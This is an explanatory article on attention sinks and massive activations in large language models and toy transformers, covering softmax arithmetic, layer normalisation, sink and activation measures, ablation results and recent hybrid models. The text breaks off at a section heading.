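# Attention sinks and massive activations in large language models and small toy transformers

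## Softmax attention and the toy models used to study it

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the input, that receives a large share of a language model's attention regardless of the token's meaning. A massive activation is a single number in the model's internal state that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude there. Large language models show both, but small transformers trained on toy tasks often seem to show neither. This matters because researchers learn much of what they know about attention from small models, where they can follow every step, and then apply those findings to large ones.

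Both behaviours arise inside one fairly short calculation.

### Tokens, the residual stream and layer normalisation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) at the start of every input. The model turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and keeps one running vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by converting the stream into one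 score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. MLP layers work on each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a head with nothing useful to contribute at some position ought to add a vector close to zero there.

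Before a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales it. For the vector at one position, this operation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) proposed a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the mean and the bias and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

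RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

After that division, every vector has length √n, so the possible outputs lie on a sphere. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that the learned weights then stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid. The layer therefore receives the stream's direction but not its original length.

When one entry is enormous, dividing by the root mean square shrinks the others to near zero. For example, if a vector has 4,096 entries, all of magnitude 1 except a single entry of 1,000, its root mean square is about 15.7. After the division, the large entry is about 64 and each of the others is about 0.06, so the layer receives almost the same vector whatever the other 4,095 entries contained.

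### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies the normalised vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it moves. The score s(i, j) that position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by √d, where d is the length of the key vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, divides by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax that follows into a region where gradients almost vanish. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the square root is the right correction if the coordinates have roughly unit variance, because the dot product then has variance of order d.

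The next step is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights:

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i)))

Each weight is positive and the weights for one position sum to exactly 1. The head then averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i:

h(i) = W_O · (A(i, 1)·v₁ + A(i, 2)·v₂ + … + A(i, i)·vᵢ)

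In matrix form, before the multiplication by W_O, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)·V, where M is the causal mask. A model that learns to predict the next token must not see it in advance, so position i may read only from positions 1 to i. The mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the score of every later position, which gives those positions zero weight because exp(−∞) is zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the same method.

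The first token has only one score in its row, and exp(s)/exp(s) = 1 for any s, so it attends only to itself in every head of every layer, whatever the query and key matrices are. Later tokens cannot affect it. If a model always starts with the same BOS token, every vector it computes at position 1 is therefore identical for every input. Position 1 is also the only position that all the others can read from, which makes it an obvious place to put a signal that should not depend on the text.

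### Why softmax cannot output nothing

Suppose a head at position 100 can attend to 100 keys, each with a logit, the score that goes into the softmax. If one special key has logit a and the other 99 have logit 0, the special key receives e^a/(e^a + 99) of the attention.

| Logit a of the special key | e^a | Weight on the special key | Weight left for the 99 ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
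| 5 | 148 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

At a = 0 no key stands out, but the head's attention weights must still sum to 1. Each of the 100 keys gets a weight of 0.01, and the head writes the average of their value vectors. The weights would still be 0.01 if every logit were lowered to −50, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect. Softmax also has no threshold below which a key gets zero weight.

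The size of the head's output in that case depends on the value vectors. If they all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their average has a length of about 0.1. If they share a common component, as value vectors produced by one learned matrix easily could, averaging does not shrink that component.

At a = 10, the ordinary tokens receive almost no attention, and the head writes a nearly exact copy of the special token's value vector (after W_O). If that vector is of ordinary length, the head adds a full-sized vector to the stream. The head writes almost nothing only if the special token has both a key with a high logit and a small value vector.

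A head could also write almost nothing in other ways, though neither of the following seems reliable. Training could shrink the value vectors of all the ordinary tokens, but the head would then have nothing to write when its output is needed. Or the ordinary value vectors could cancel, but this would have to happen on every text the model processes.

The logit that a head needs also rises with the length of the text. To put 0.99 of its attention on the special key, a head needs a logit of about 9.2 against 99 ordinary keys and about 13.8 against 9,999. A logit of 10, which is ample in the table, would put only 0.69 of the attention on the special key in the longer text. The increase is logarithmic, so it is manageable, but a head that must stay inactive in long contexts needs a special key with a logit well above the rest.

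This reasoning shows what a softmax head would need if outputting almost nothing were useful, but it doesn't prove that trained models solve the problem this way.

### The toy transformers

A toy transformer has about one to three layers. Researchers train it on a synthetic task or a text corpus, often a small one, so that they can analyse the model fully. Toy transformers differ from one another in ways that matter a good deal for attention sinks.

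Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models, which had zero, one or two layers of softmax attention and no MLP layers. The models typically had 12 heads with 64 dimensions each and were trained on real text. They dropped the MLPs partly because they had made little progress in understanding them. Without MLPs, if one holds the attention weights fixed at the values recorded during a run, the output logits become a linear function of the input tokens. Each head then separates into two matrices that can be studied independently. The QK (query-key) circuit gives the score between any two tokens, and the OV (output-value) circuit gives the effect that attending to a given source token has on the next-token prediction.

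In the one-layer case, the query-key and output-value circuits can both be multiplied out into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Even here, the model is "fully analysed" only in a limited sense. With about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare the understanding it gives to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. They also kept layer normalisation in the models but left it out of most of the equations, reasoning that it amounts to a variable rescaling of each vector. This is a mild simplification for ordinary vectors, but it omits much of what matters when one entry is a thousand times larger than the rest.

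Synthetic tasks replace real text with sequences for which the correct output is known. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) uses sequences made up of a BOS token, one trigger token at a random position, and other tokens that carry random numbers. The model must output the mean of all the tokens so far, excluding BOS, at the trigger and the zero vector everywhere else. The experimenter therefore knows exactly which positions the head should write nothing at, which nobody knows for a head in a large language model.

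Ran-Milo also trains a version with unnormalised attention, whose weights do not have to sum to one. It replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and divides by the number of earlier positions. If every score is negative, every weight is zero and the head outputs zero. The division only rescales the weights, so they still do not have to sum to one. Other unnormalised forms include sigmoid attention, which maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, and attention that uses the raw dot products as weights.

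Other toy models change the MLP layers. An ordinary MLP applies a function such as ReLU to each of its neurons. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, points out that the weights of such a layer explain little by themselves, because one has to run an input through the layer to learn which neurons it switches on. A bilinear layer instead multiplies two linear maps of the input entry by entry, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), and has no other nonlinearity. Entry a of the result is the sum of W(a, j)·V(a, k)·xⱼ·xₖ over all pairs j and k. Each pair of inputs therefore has a fixed coefficient that one can read from the weights without running any data.

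In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) arrange the coefficients for one output direction into a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors show the input patterns that drive that output. They used methods of this kind on a small language model and found a small circuit that flips the sentiment of the next word after "not".

Attention can be made bilinear too. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate two dot-product patterns from two sets of queries and keys and multiply them entry by entry, without a softmax. They trained a two-layer transformer of this type on The Pile, a large public text dataset. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models of about 500 million parameters on web text and found that the bilinear variant needed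 roughly 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss as softmax attention. He estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. In his runs at a smaller size, the bilinear variants did much worse.

"Bilinear" can describe a model's MLP or its attention, and the two changes have opposite implications for sinks. A bilinear MLP does not change the attention formula. Sharkey's equations keep the softmax, so it is as hard for a head to write nothing as it is in any other softmax transformer. Bilinear attention removes this difficulty because its weights can be zero or negative. The absence of a sink in a "bilinear" toy model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the MLP or the attention is bilinear.

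### Circuit descriptions and what it means for one to transfer

A circuit description explains which heads and layers compute a behaviour, and how. Elhage and colleagues give a small example from their one-layer models. In the phrase "keep in mind", a head at the token "in" attends back to "keep" (the QK circuit), and attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind" (the OV circuit). The same head handles "keep at bay". The description predicts that this head will also make the errors "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because what it writes depends only on the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues report that such errors are frequent in their models.

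Saying that such a description transfers to a large model can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the large model has a head that behaves the same way on the inputs tested. A stronger claim is that the parts also connect as they do in the toy model, with the same earlier head supplying the same information. An even stronger claim is that the description is complete, so that nothing it omits makes much difference to the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues make the second kind of claim for induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They expect their methods to cover less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters, because MLP layers hold two thirds and many attention heads interact with those layers.

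Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, as an experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues shows. They trained an image classifier for digits to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. It did so on 96% of attempts, while its accuracy on unaltered test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how sharply different methods of comparison separated the versions of the model from before and after the change. Comparing outputs on clean images gave only 0.09. Comparing them on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that test requires knowing about the diamond beforehand. Their own measure, which compares weights and needs no data, gave 0.24 for the whole model and 0.43 for the digit 9.

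The measure works only for models built entirely from polynomial operations, such as bilinear layers, which excludes most state-of-the-art architectures. It therefore can't be used to compare a toy softmax model with a large one. Any claim that findings transfer between the two has to be based on tests with particular inputs and on interventions inside the network.

Sinks and massive activations make that kind of claim harder to defend. A toy description might read "this head attends to the previous token and copies it". If the matching head in a large model puts nine tenths of its attention on the first token, the description covers only the remaining tenth, and the rest still has to be explained. It is also not settled whether toy transformers lack sinks and massive activations. Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2021 that heads in their two-layer model sometimes use certain tokens as a "default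 or resting position" with a small value vector, as the softmax arithmetic would lead us to expect. Where sinks and massive activations are missing, the reason may be the small size of the models, or it may be the task, the training and the form of attention. It is also unclear which findings from a model without them still hold in a model that has them.

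## What trained language models do

Whether a toy transformer lacks an attention sink depends on how the term is defined, and researchers had observed the behaviour for several years before anyone settled on a measure. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the early observations. In 2019, two groups found that heads in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, tend to focus on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found values as large as 3,000 in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2. In 2023, Heimersheim and Turner found that the vector of GPT-2's first token grows much faster from layer to layer than those of other tokens. The name "attention sink" comes from Xiao and colleagues (2023), who showed that large language models attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text regardless of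 what those tokens mean.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds the condition that a sink token must carry little information, since a token can draw heavy attention because it is important. This condition is sensible but hard to put into a formula, and the usual measures leave it out.

### Measuring an attention sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, start with a single head reading a text of T tokens. For token k, they average the attention it receives from every position that can see it, which means positions k to T:

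α(k) = (A(k, k) + A(k+1, k) + … + A(T, k)) / (T − k + 1)

A head has a sink at token k if α(k) exceeds a threshold ε. The model's score for token k is the percentage of its heads, across all layers, that have a sink there. Gu and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and T to 64, and average the score over 100 texts.

A score of 90% for the first token therefore means that 90% of heads give it more than 0.3 of their attention on average, not that it receives 90% of all attention. A head that gives it 0.31 counts the same as one that gives it 0.99, and a head that gives it 0.29 doesn't count.

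Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. In their tests, the score tended to fall as texts got longer, more clearly at higher thresholds. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but not very sensitive to length, and they keep the text length T fixed when comparing models.

Some of the effect of length is arithmetic. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1 at position 1, 1/2 at position 2, 1/3 at position 3 and so on. Over 64 tokens these weights average 0.074, and the threshold is about four times that. Over 1,024 tokens the average is 0.007. Over nine tokens it is 0.31, which is above the threshold, so even this head would count as having a sink. Anyone who applies the measure to a toy task with very short sequences has to allow for this.

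The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink at the first token in four of the models that Gu and colleagues measured.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

The scores for random tokens show that most of these heads form a sink even when the text is meaningless. Gu and colleagues also found almost no difference among 17 kinds of text, including legal opinions, computer code and emails. Training a model to follow instructions usually changes the score little (LLaMA3-8B goes from 99.02% to 98.85%), although Mistral-7B drops to 88.34%. The zeros in the last column are good evidence about where sinks come from, but explaining them requires massive activations.

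Other measures can give quite different answers. One criterion in the survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues adds up all the attention a token receives and calls the token a sink if the total is more than, say, 1,000 times the average for all tokens. Each position gives out 1 unit of attention, so the average total is always 1, and no token in a text of T tokens can receive more than T. With a factor of 1,000, a text shorter than 1,000 tokens therefore cannot contain a sink, and in a text of 4,096 tokens a sink would need about a quarter of the head's attention. By this criterion, a toy model with short sequences has no sinks, however it distributes its attention.

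### What counts as a massive activation

Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. They apply this test to each number, or activation, in the residual stream after a layer has added its output. The table shows the largest magnitudes they found at one layer in each of three models.

| Magnitude | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
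|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622 | 1,264 | 7,100 |
| Second | 1,547 | 781 | 5,296 |
| Third | 802 | 51 | 1,014.5 |
| Fourth | 477 | 50.5 | 468 |
| Fifth | 157 | 47 | 303 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is more than 10,000 times the median, while the value at the top 1% mark is only about 1. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at one layer of this model, and at most four of them are massive. The fifth value in the table, 157, meets the first condition but is only about 800 times the median.

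Sun and colleagues call their definition loose, and others have applied it loosely. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) strictly requires a massive activation to be at least 1,000 times the median, but it reports that massive activations remain in a model with a largest value of 1,512 and a median of 3.1, a ratio of about 490. The exact thresholds don't matter when the largest values are in the thousands and the median is 0.2, but they could matter in a small model, where the largest value might be 80 or 150.

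### Where massive activations sit

Sun and colleagues ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each through the models to find where massive activations occur. The activations always appeared in the same few dimensions of each model's residual stream: 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral-8x7B. Zhao and colleagues (2023) had already found an unusually large layer-normalisation weight at dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, and the model collapsed when they set that weight to zero.

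Massive activations also appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers, they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They start at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. An MLP layer adds them to the residual stream, and a late layer removes them by adding nearly opposite values. In some models, such as Phi-2 and OPT, they instead build up over many layers.

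The tokens that carry them differ from model to model. Sun and colleagues sort the models into three classes:

- LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2 have massive activations at the first token only.
- LLaMA2-7B and its chat version have them at the first token and at the first "strong" delimiter, meaning a period or a newline.
- LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 have them at the first token, at various delimiters including commas, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of".

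Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations appear at the first token because it is the only one visible from every position in a text, and at tokens such as a period or "of" because they carry so little content that the model loses almost nothing by overwriting them. The late onset would also fit, since the first few layers could copy a token's meaning to other positions before a later layer overwrites it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and there are exceptions. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, Owen and colleagues found massive activations at meaningful words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold".

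The format of the input can also determine whether a model has massive activations. Sun and colleagues left out the BOS token in most of their tests. When they added it, the massive activations stayed in the same locations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but some of those in Mixtral-8x7B moved to BOS. Owen and colleagues tested each model with and without BOS, and found that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with it. Testing these models only without BOS would have missed the phenomenon. A null result from a toy model may likewise be due to the input format, especially if the input has no fixed first token.

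### Outlier features

A massive activation is a single large value, at one token and in one dimension of the residual stream. It is easy to confuse with an outlier feature, which is a whole dimension that is large at many tokens. Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features in 2022.

Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations occur in the same dimensions as outlier features. They used the earlier definition, under which a dimension is an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none of them held massive activations.

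The separation follows partly from the definitions, since a dimension that is enormous at two tokens and ordinary at the other 4,094 falls far short of the required 6% of tokens. The definitions still allow a dimension to be moderately large at many tokens and enormous at a few, but that doesn't happen in these two models. The distinction matters when someone reports "outliers" in a small model, because a dimension that reaches 8 at half the tokens is an outlier in the older sense but will not turn any one token into a nearly constant vector.

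### What happens when researchers remove or freeze them

To test whether the massive activations, four numbers out of 40,000, are a harmless quirk of training, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 5.47 tokens.

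Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero raised the model's perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.47 to infinity. Its mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing. Setting the same activations to their average values over 100 other texts gave a perplexity of 5.47 and an accuracy of 68.94%.

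As a control, they set an equal number of median-sized activations to zero, and performance did not drop. But changing 0.2 to 0 hardly moves the vector, while changing 2,500 to 0 moves it a long way, so the control doesn't show whether any edit that large would ruin performance. The test with the averages is more informative.

Sun and colleagues found that removing massive activations damages the model but replacing them with their averages does not, as we would expect if they worked as biases. A bias is the term b in a linear layer y = Wx + b, and it is the same for every input. If the exact sizes of the activations carried information about the text, replacing them with averages from other texts would have destroyed that information and raised perplexity. The activations also vary little relative to their size. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,556.8 and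 a standard deviation of 141. By contrast, an activation in the top 1% had a mean of −0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so its variation was several times the size of its mean.

The values of these massive activations are constant, but their locations can depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, one pair appears at the first period, wherever that period falls.

Owen and colleagues repeated the test with BOS on a wider range of models. The table combines some of their WikiText perplexities with results for the two LLaMA2 models that Sun and colleagues tested without BOS.

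| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B (Sun and colleagues) | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B (Sun and colleagues) | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
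| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The last column supports interpreting massive activations as biases in every model listed. Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations are both fixed and important, but the column of zeros contradicts their importance for Phi-4-14B, Gemma-3-12B and OPT-6.7B, which degrade very little without them. Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to distinguish these models from those that degrade more. Degradation tends to be worse in models where the large values appear suddenly, stay flat and vanish suddenly, but Gemma-7B degrades severely without following that pattern.

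One model, OLMo-2-7B, has no massive activations. Its predecessor, OLMo-7B, does have them, and without them its perplexity rises from 7.14 to 15,550. So a capable language model with seven billion parameters can work without massive activations, and something in its architecture or training must explain why.

### From massive activation to sink

A huge value in the residual stream attracts attention because of the layer normalisation before each attention head, though this link is not obvious.

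Take a first token whose vector has 4,096 entries, with 2,500 in one dimension, −1,500 in another and 0.2 in the rest. This is close to what LLaMA2-7B contains. Its root mean square is

√((2,500² + 1,500² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 45.6

After the division, the two large entries are about 55 and −33, and each of the others is about 0.004. An ordinary token with 0.2 in every dimension would have 1 in every dimension after the division, so the first token's small entries, and whatever they encoded, are more than 200 times smaller than they would be in an ordinary token. Together, the 4,094 small entries make up about 0.002% of the vector's squared length. Sun and colleagues observed this at layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B, where the first token and the first period both became sparse vectors with two entries that stood out, and the two vectors were extremely similar.

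The head then multiplies the vector by its key matrix. Leaving aside the learned weights of the normalisation, which are constants too, the key is

k ≈ 55 × (column 1415 of the key matrix) − 33 × (column 2533 of the key matrix)

plus a tiny remainder from the other dimensions. The columns do not change after training, so the key is nearly the same for every text. Even the small variation in the massive activations may disappear at this point. The standard deviations that Sun and colleagues report for the two largest are both about 5.5% of the mean. If the two values rise and fall together, their ratio stays fixed, and normalisation preserves only the ratio. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, do report nearly fixed ratios between these dimensions. They describe the resulting vectors as implicit parameters of the model, since a vector that never changes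 might as well be a set of weights.

A constant key attracts attention only if queries match it. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, from about the second layer, the first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. Normalisation explains part of this, because it gives all vectors about the same length. The learned weights must account for the rest, either by responding weakly to the two large dimensions or by letting their contributions cancel.

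The first token's key is short, but it gets high attention scores because of its angle to the query. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and Gu and colleagues found that this cosine is much larger for the first token's key than for others. A large cosine can outweigh a short key. Suppose the query has length 20 and the head has 128 dimensions. A sink key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.9 gives a dot product of 90, and an ordinary key of length 15 with a cosine of 0.1 gives 30. Dividing by √128 gives scores of about 8.0 and 2.7. With this gap of 5.3, the sink gets about two thirds of the attention against 99 ordinary keys.

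In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, many scores between ordinary tokens are negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a slightly positive score is enough to give a token a large attention weight when the other scores are well below zero.

The last step concerns what the head writes. Sun and colleagues split its output, before the output matrix, into a part from the sink tokens and a part from all the others:

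output at i = Σ (sink tokens j) A(i, j)·vⱼ + Σ (other tokens j) A(i, j)·vⱼ

A sink token's value vector is nearly constant because it comes from the same nearly constant vector as its key. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B are "Summer" and the first period, and the first sum was almost identical at every position. It was also very similar across four other short texts, at layers 3, 15 and 30. This sum is the implicit attention bias, a constant that the head adds without having a bias parameter.

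The sink's term can vary between positions because the weight A(i, j) can change, even though the value vector hardly does. If a head gives the sink 0.95 of its attention at one position and 0.4 at another, the term more than halves. The sum that Sun and colleagues plotted is steady because most attention goes to the sink at most positions.

Sun and colleagues argue that the model needs the constant term, and they report that a GPT-2 trained with an explicit key and value bias forms no massive activations. Gu and colleagues emphasize that the sink's value vector is small, so the sink mainly absorbs attention and contributes little. The two accounts are compatible as long as the term is small but not zero, though they disagree about whether the model benefits mainly from the constant term or from the sink absorbing attention.

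### How firmly the two are tied

The timing and location of massive activations support the idea that they lead to attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and attention concentrates on the same tokens from layer 3 onwards. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, and its attention concentrates there. LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2 also have them at some later tokens, which receive heavy attention too.

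The result of the repeated-token test is less likely to be a coincidence. Gu and colleagues fed the models one random token repeated 64 times. LLaMA and Mistral models encode position by rotating queries and keys and add no position information to the residual stream, so every position begins with the same vector. Averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector whatever the weights, so the positions remain identical to one another after each layer. If the first token acquires massive activations, all the others do too. Because all 64 tokens then attract attention equally, the score for the first token falls from over 90% to zero.

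GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, so its positions differ even when the tokens are identical, and GPT2-XL keeps a sink score of 62.28% on such input. When Gu and colleagues swapped the position vectors of positions 1 and 5, the score dropped to 1.44% at position 1 and rose to 57.63% at position 5, so the sink moved with the vector. In GPT-2, then, the first token is the sink because of its learned position vector, and the causal mask alone does not fix the sink there.

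Direct interventions provide similar but less clear evidence. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that reduce the length of the massive activation. Sinks generally weakened as it shrank, but not smoothly or predictably.

Massive activations can therefore lead to sinks, but sinks also seem to form without them. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model with every normalisation layer replaced by a function that squashes each entry separately. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, so the model had no massive activations. The mechanism described above also could not operate, because nothing divided the vector by its root mean square. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also report that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations while sinks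 remain. They conclude that the two occur together largely because of how current transformers arrange their normalisation layers.

Even with normalisation in place, an attention sink can persist when massive activations shrink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a learned gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 0.297 of the attention. The two phenomena therefore need separate measurements in small models, since a toy model whose largest activation is 20 could still have a sink.

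### Open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the measurements so far come from models released between 2019 and 2024. Newer models behave much the same, with some additions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that massive activations in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, both from 2025, first appear at the MLP of the seventh layer, which is later than in LLaMA2-7B but still in the first fifth of the network. They disappear in the last two layers of both Qwen3 models.

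Some recent models form additional sinks in their middle layers. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-4B the primary sinks appear at layer 6 and other tokens become secondary sinks at layer 16. Secondary sinks appear at layer 22 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model. Llama-3.1-8B and the two smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, showed no secondary sinks. A score that measures only attention to the first token would miss secondary sinks.

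*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler score for heads in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B: the average attention that BOS receives in a head, with no threshold. It then removes one head at a time and compares the head's score with the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a high-scoring head changed accuracy very little. This would be expected if such heads mostly write a small constant, but removing a single head is a mild test because other heads may do the same job.

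Each attention head in OpenAI's gpt-oss models has a learned sink logit, an extra term in the softmax that can take up attention without belonging to any token. This lets a head contribute little without attending to BOS. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that the 20-billion-parameter version still has massive activations at BOS, which suggests that they do more than give inactive heads a token to attend to. The paper's explanation is that the sink logit has no value vector, so the model still uses BOS to supply a constant term.

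*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It covers 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. These hybrid models use full softmax attention in only some of their layers. The other layers use linear attention or a similar method, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In these models, the large values rise just before a full-attention layer and tend to fall again after it, rather than staying flat through the middle of the network.

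Su and colleagues also studied ten smaller hybrids with one full-attention layer in every 12. They tracked the token that drew the most attention and checked where its largest activation peaked within each run of linear layers. In at least 99.4% of cases, the peak came in the layer directly before full attention. With one full-attention layer in every three, the values stayed high between the peaks, and with full attention in every layer, the peaks merged into the familiar plateau. When they trained models with a single full-attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, the peak moved with that layer.

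This ties massive activations to softmax attention more directly than a study of a standard transformer could, because every layer of a standard transformer has softmax attention, which leaves no layers without it for comparison. However, Su and colleagues use the term "massive activations" more broadly, for entries several orders of magnitude above typical values, and do not require them to exceed 100. They found that gating the output of full attention, as Qwen3.5 does, makes the peaks much smaller without moving them, so some may not meet the older criterion.

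Removing the peaks lowers the accuracy of the models that have them. Su and colleagues deleted only the four largest entries at the input of each full-attention layer in six of the smaller hybrids. Average accuracy over their benchmarks fell by 21.9% to 63.6% of its original level, depending on the model.

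## The view that size makes the difference

If attention sinks and massive activations develop only in models above a certain size, size alone explains why toy transformers lack them. The sink scores that Gu and colleagues measured seem to support this view. The table lists six models in order of size, with the percentage of heads in each that have a sink at the first token.

| Model | Parameters | Heads with a sink (%) |
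|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style, trained by Gu and colleagues | 60 million | 18.18 |
| LLaMA-style, trained by Gu and colleagues | 1 billion | 45.11 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 77.00 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 92.47 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 8 billion | 99.02 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 91.69 |

The score rises steeply with size, but the models also differ in many other ways. The 60-million-parameter model was trained on 5 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained the LLaMA models on trillions. GPT2-XL encodes position differently from the others and was trained on different text. It scores 32 points above the 1-billion-parameter model, which is not much smaller. At the top of the range, the score no longer rises with size, since LLaMA2-13B scores below both LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The table is compatible with an effect of size but can't establish one.

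### Why larger models might need sinks

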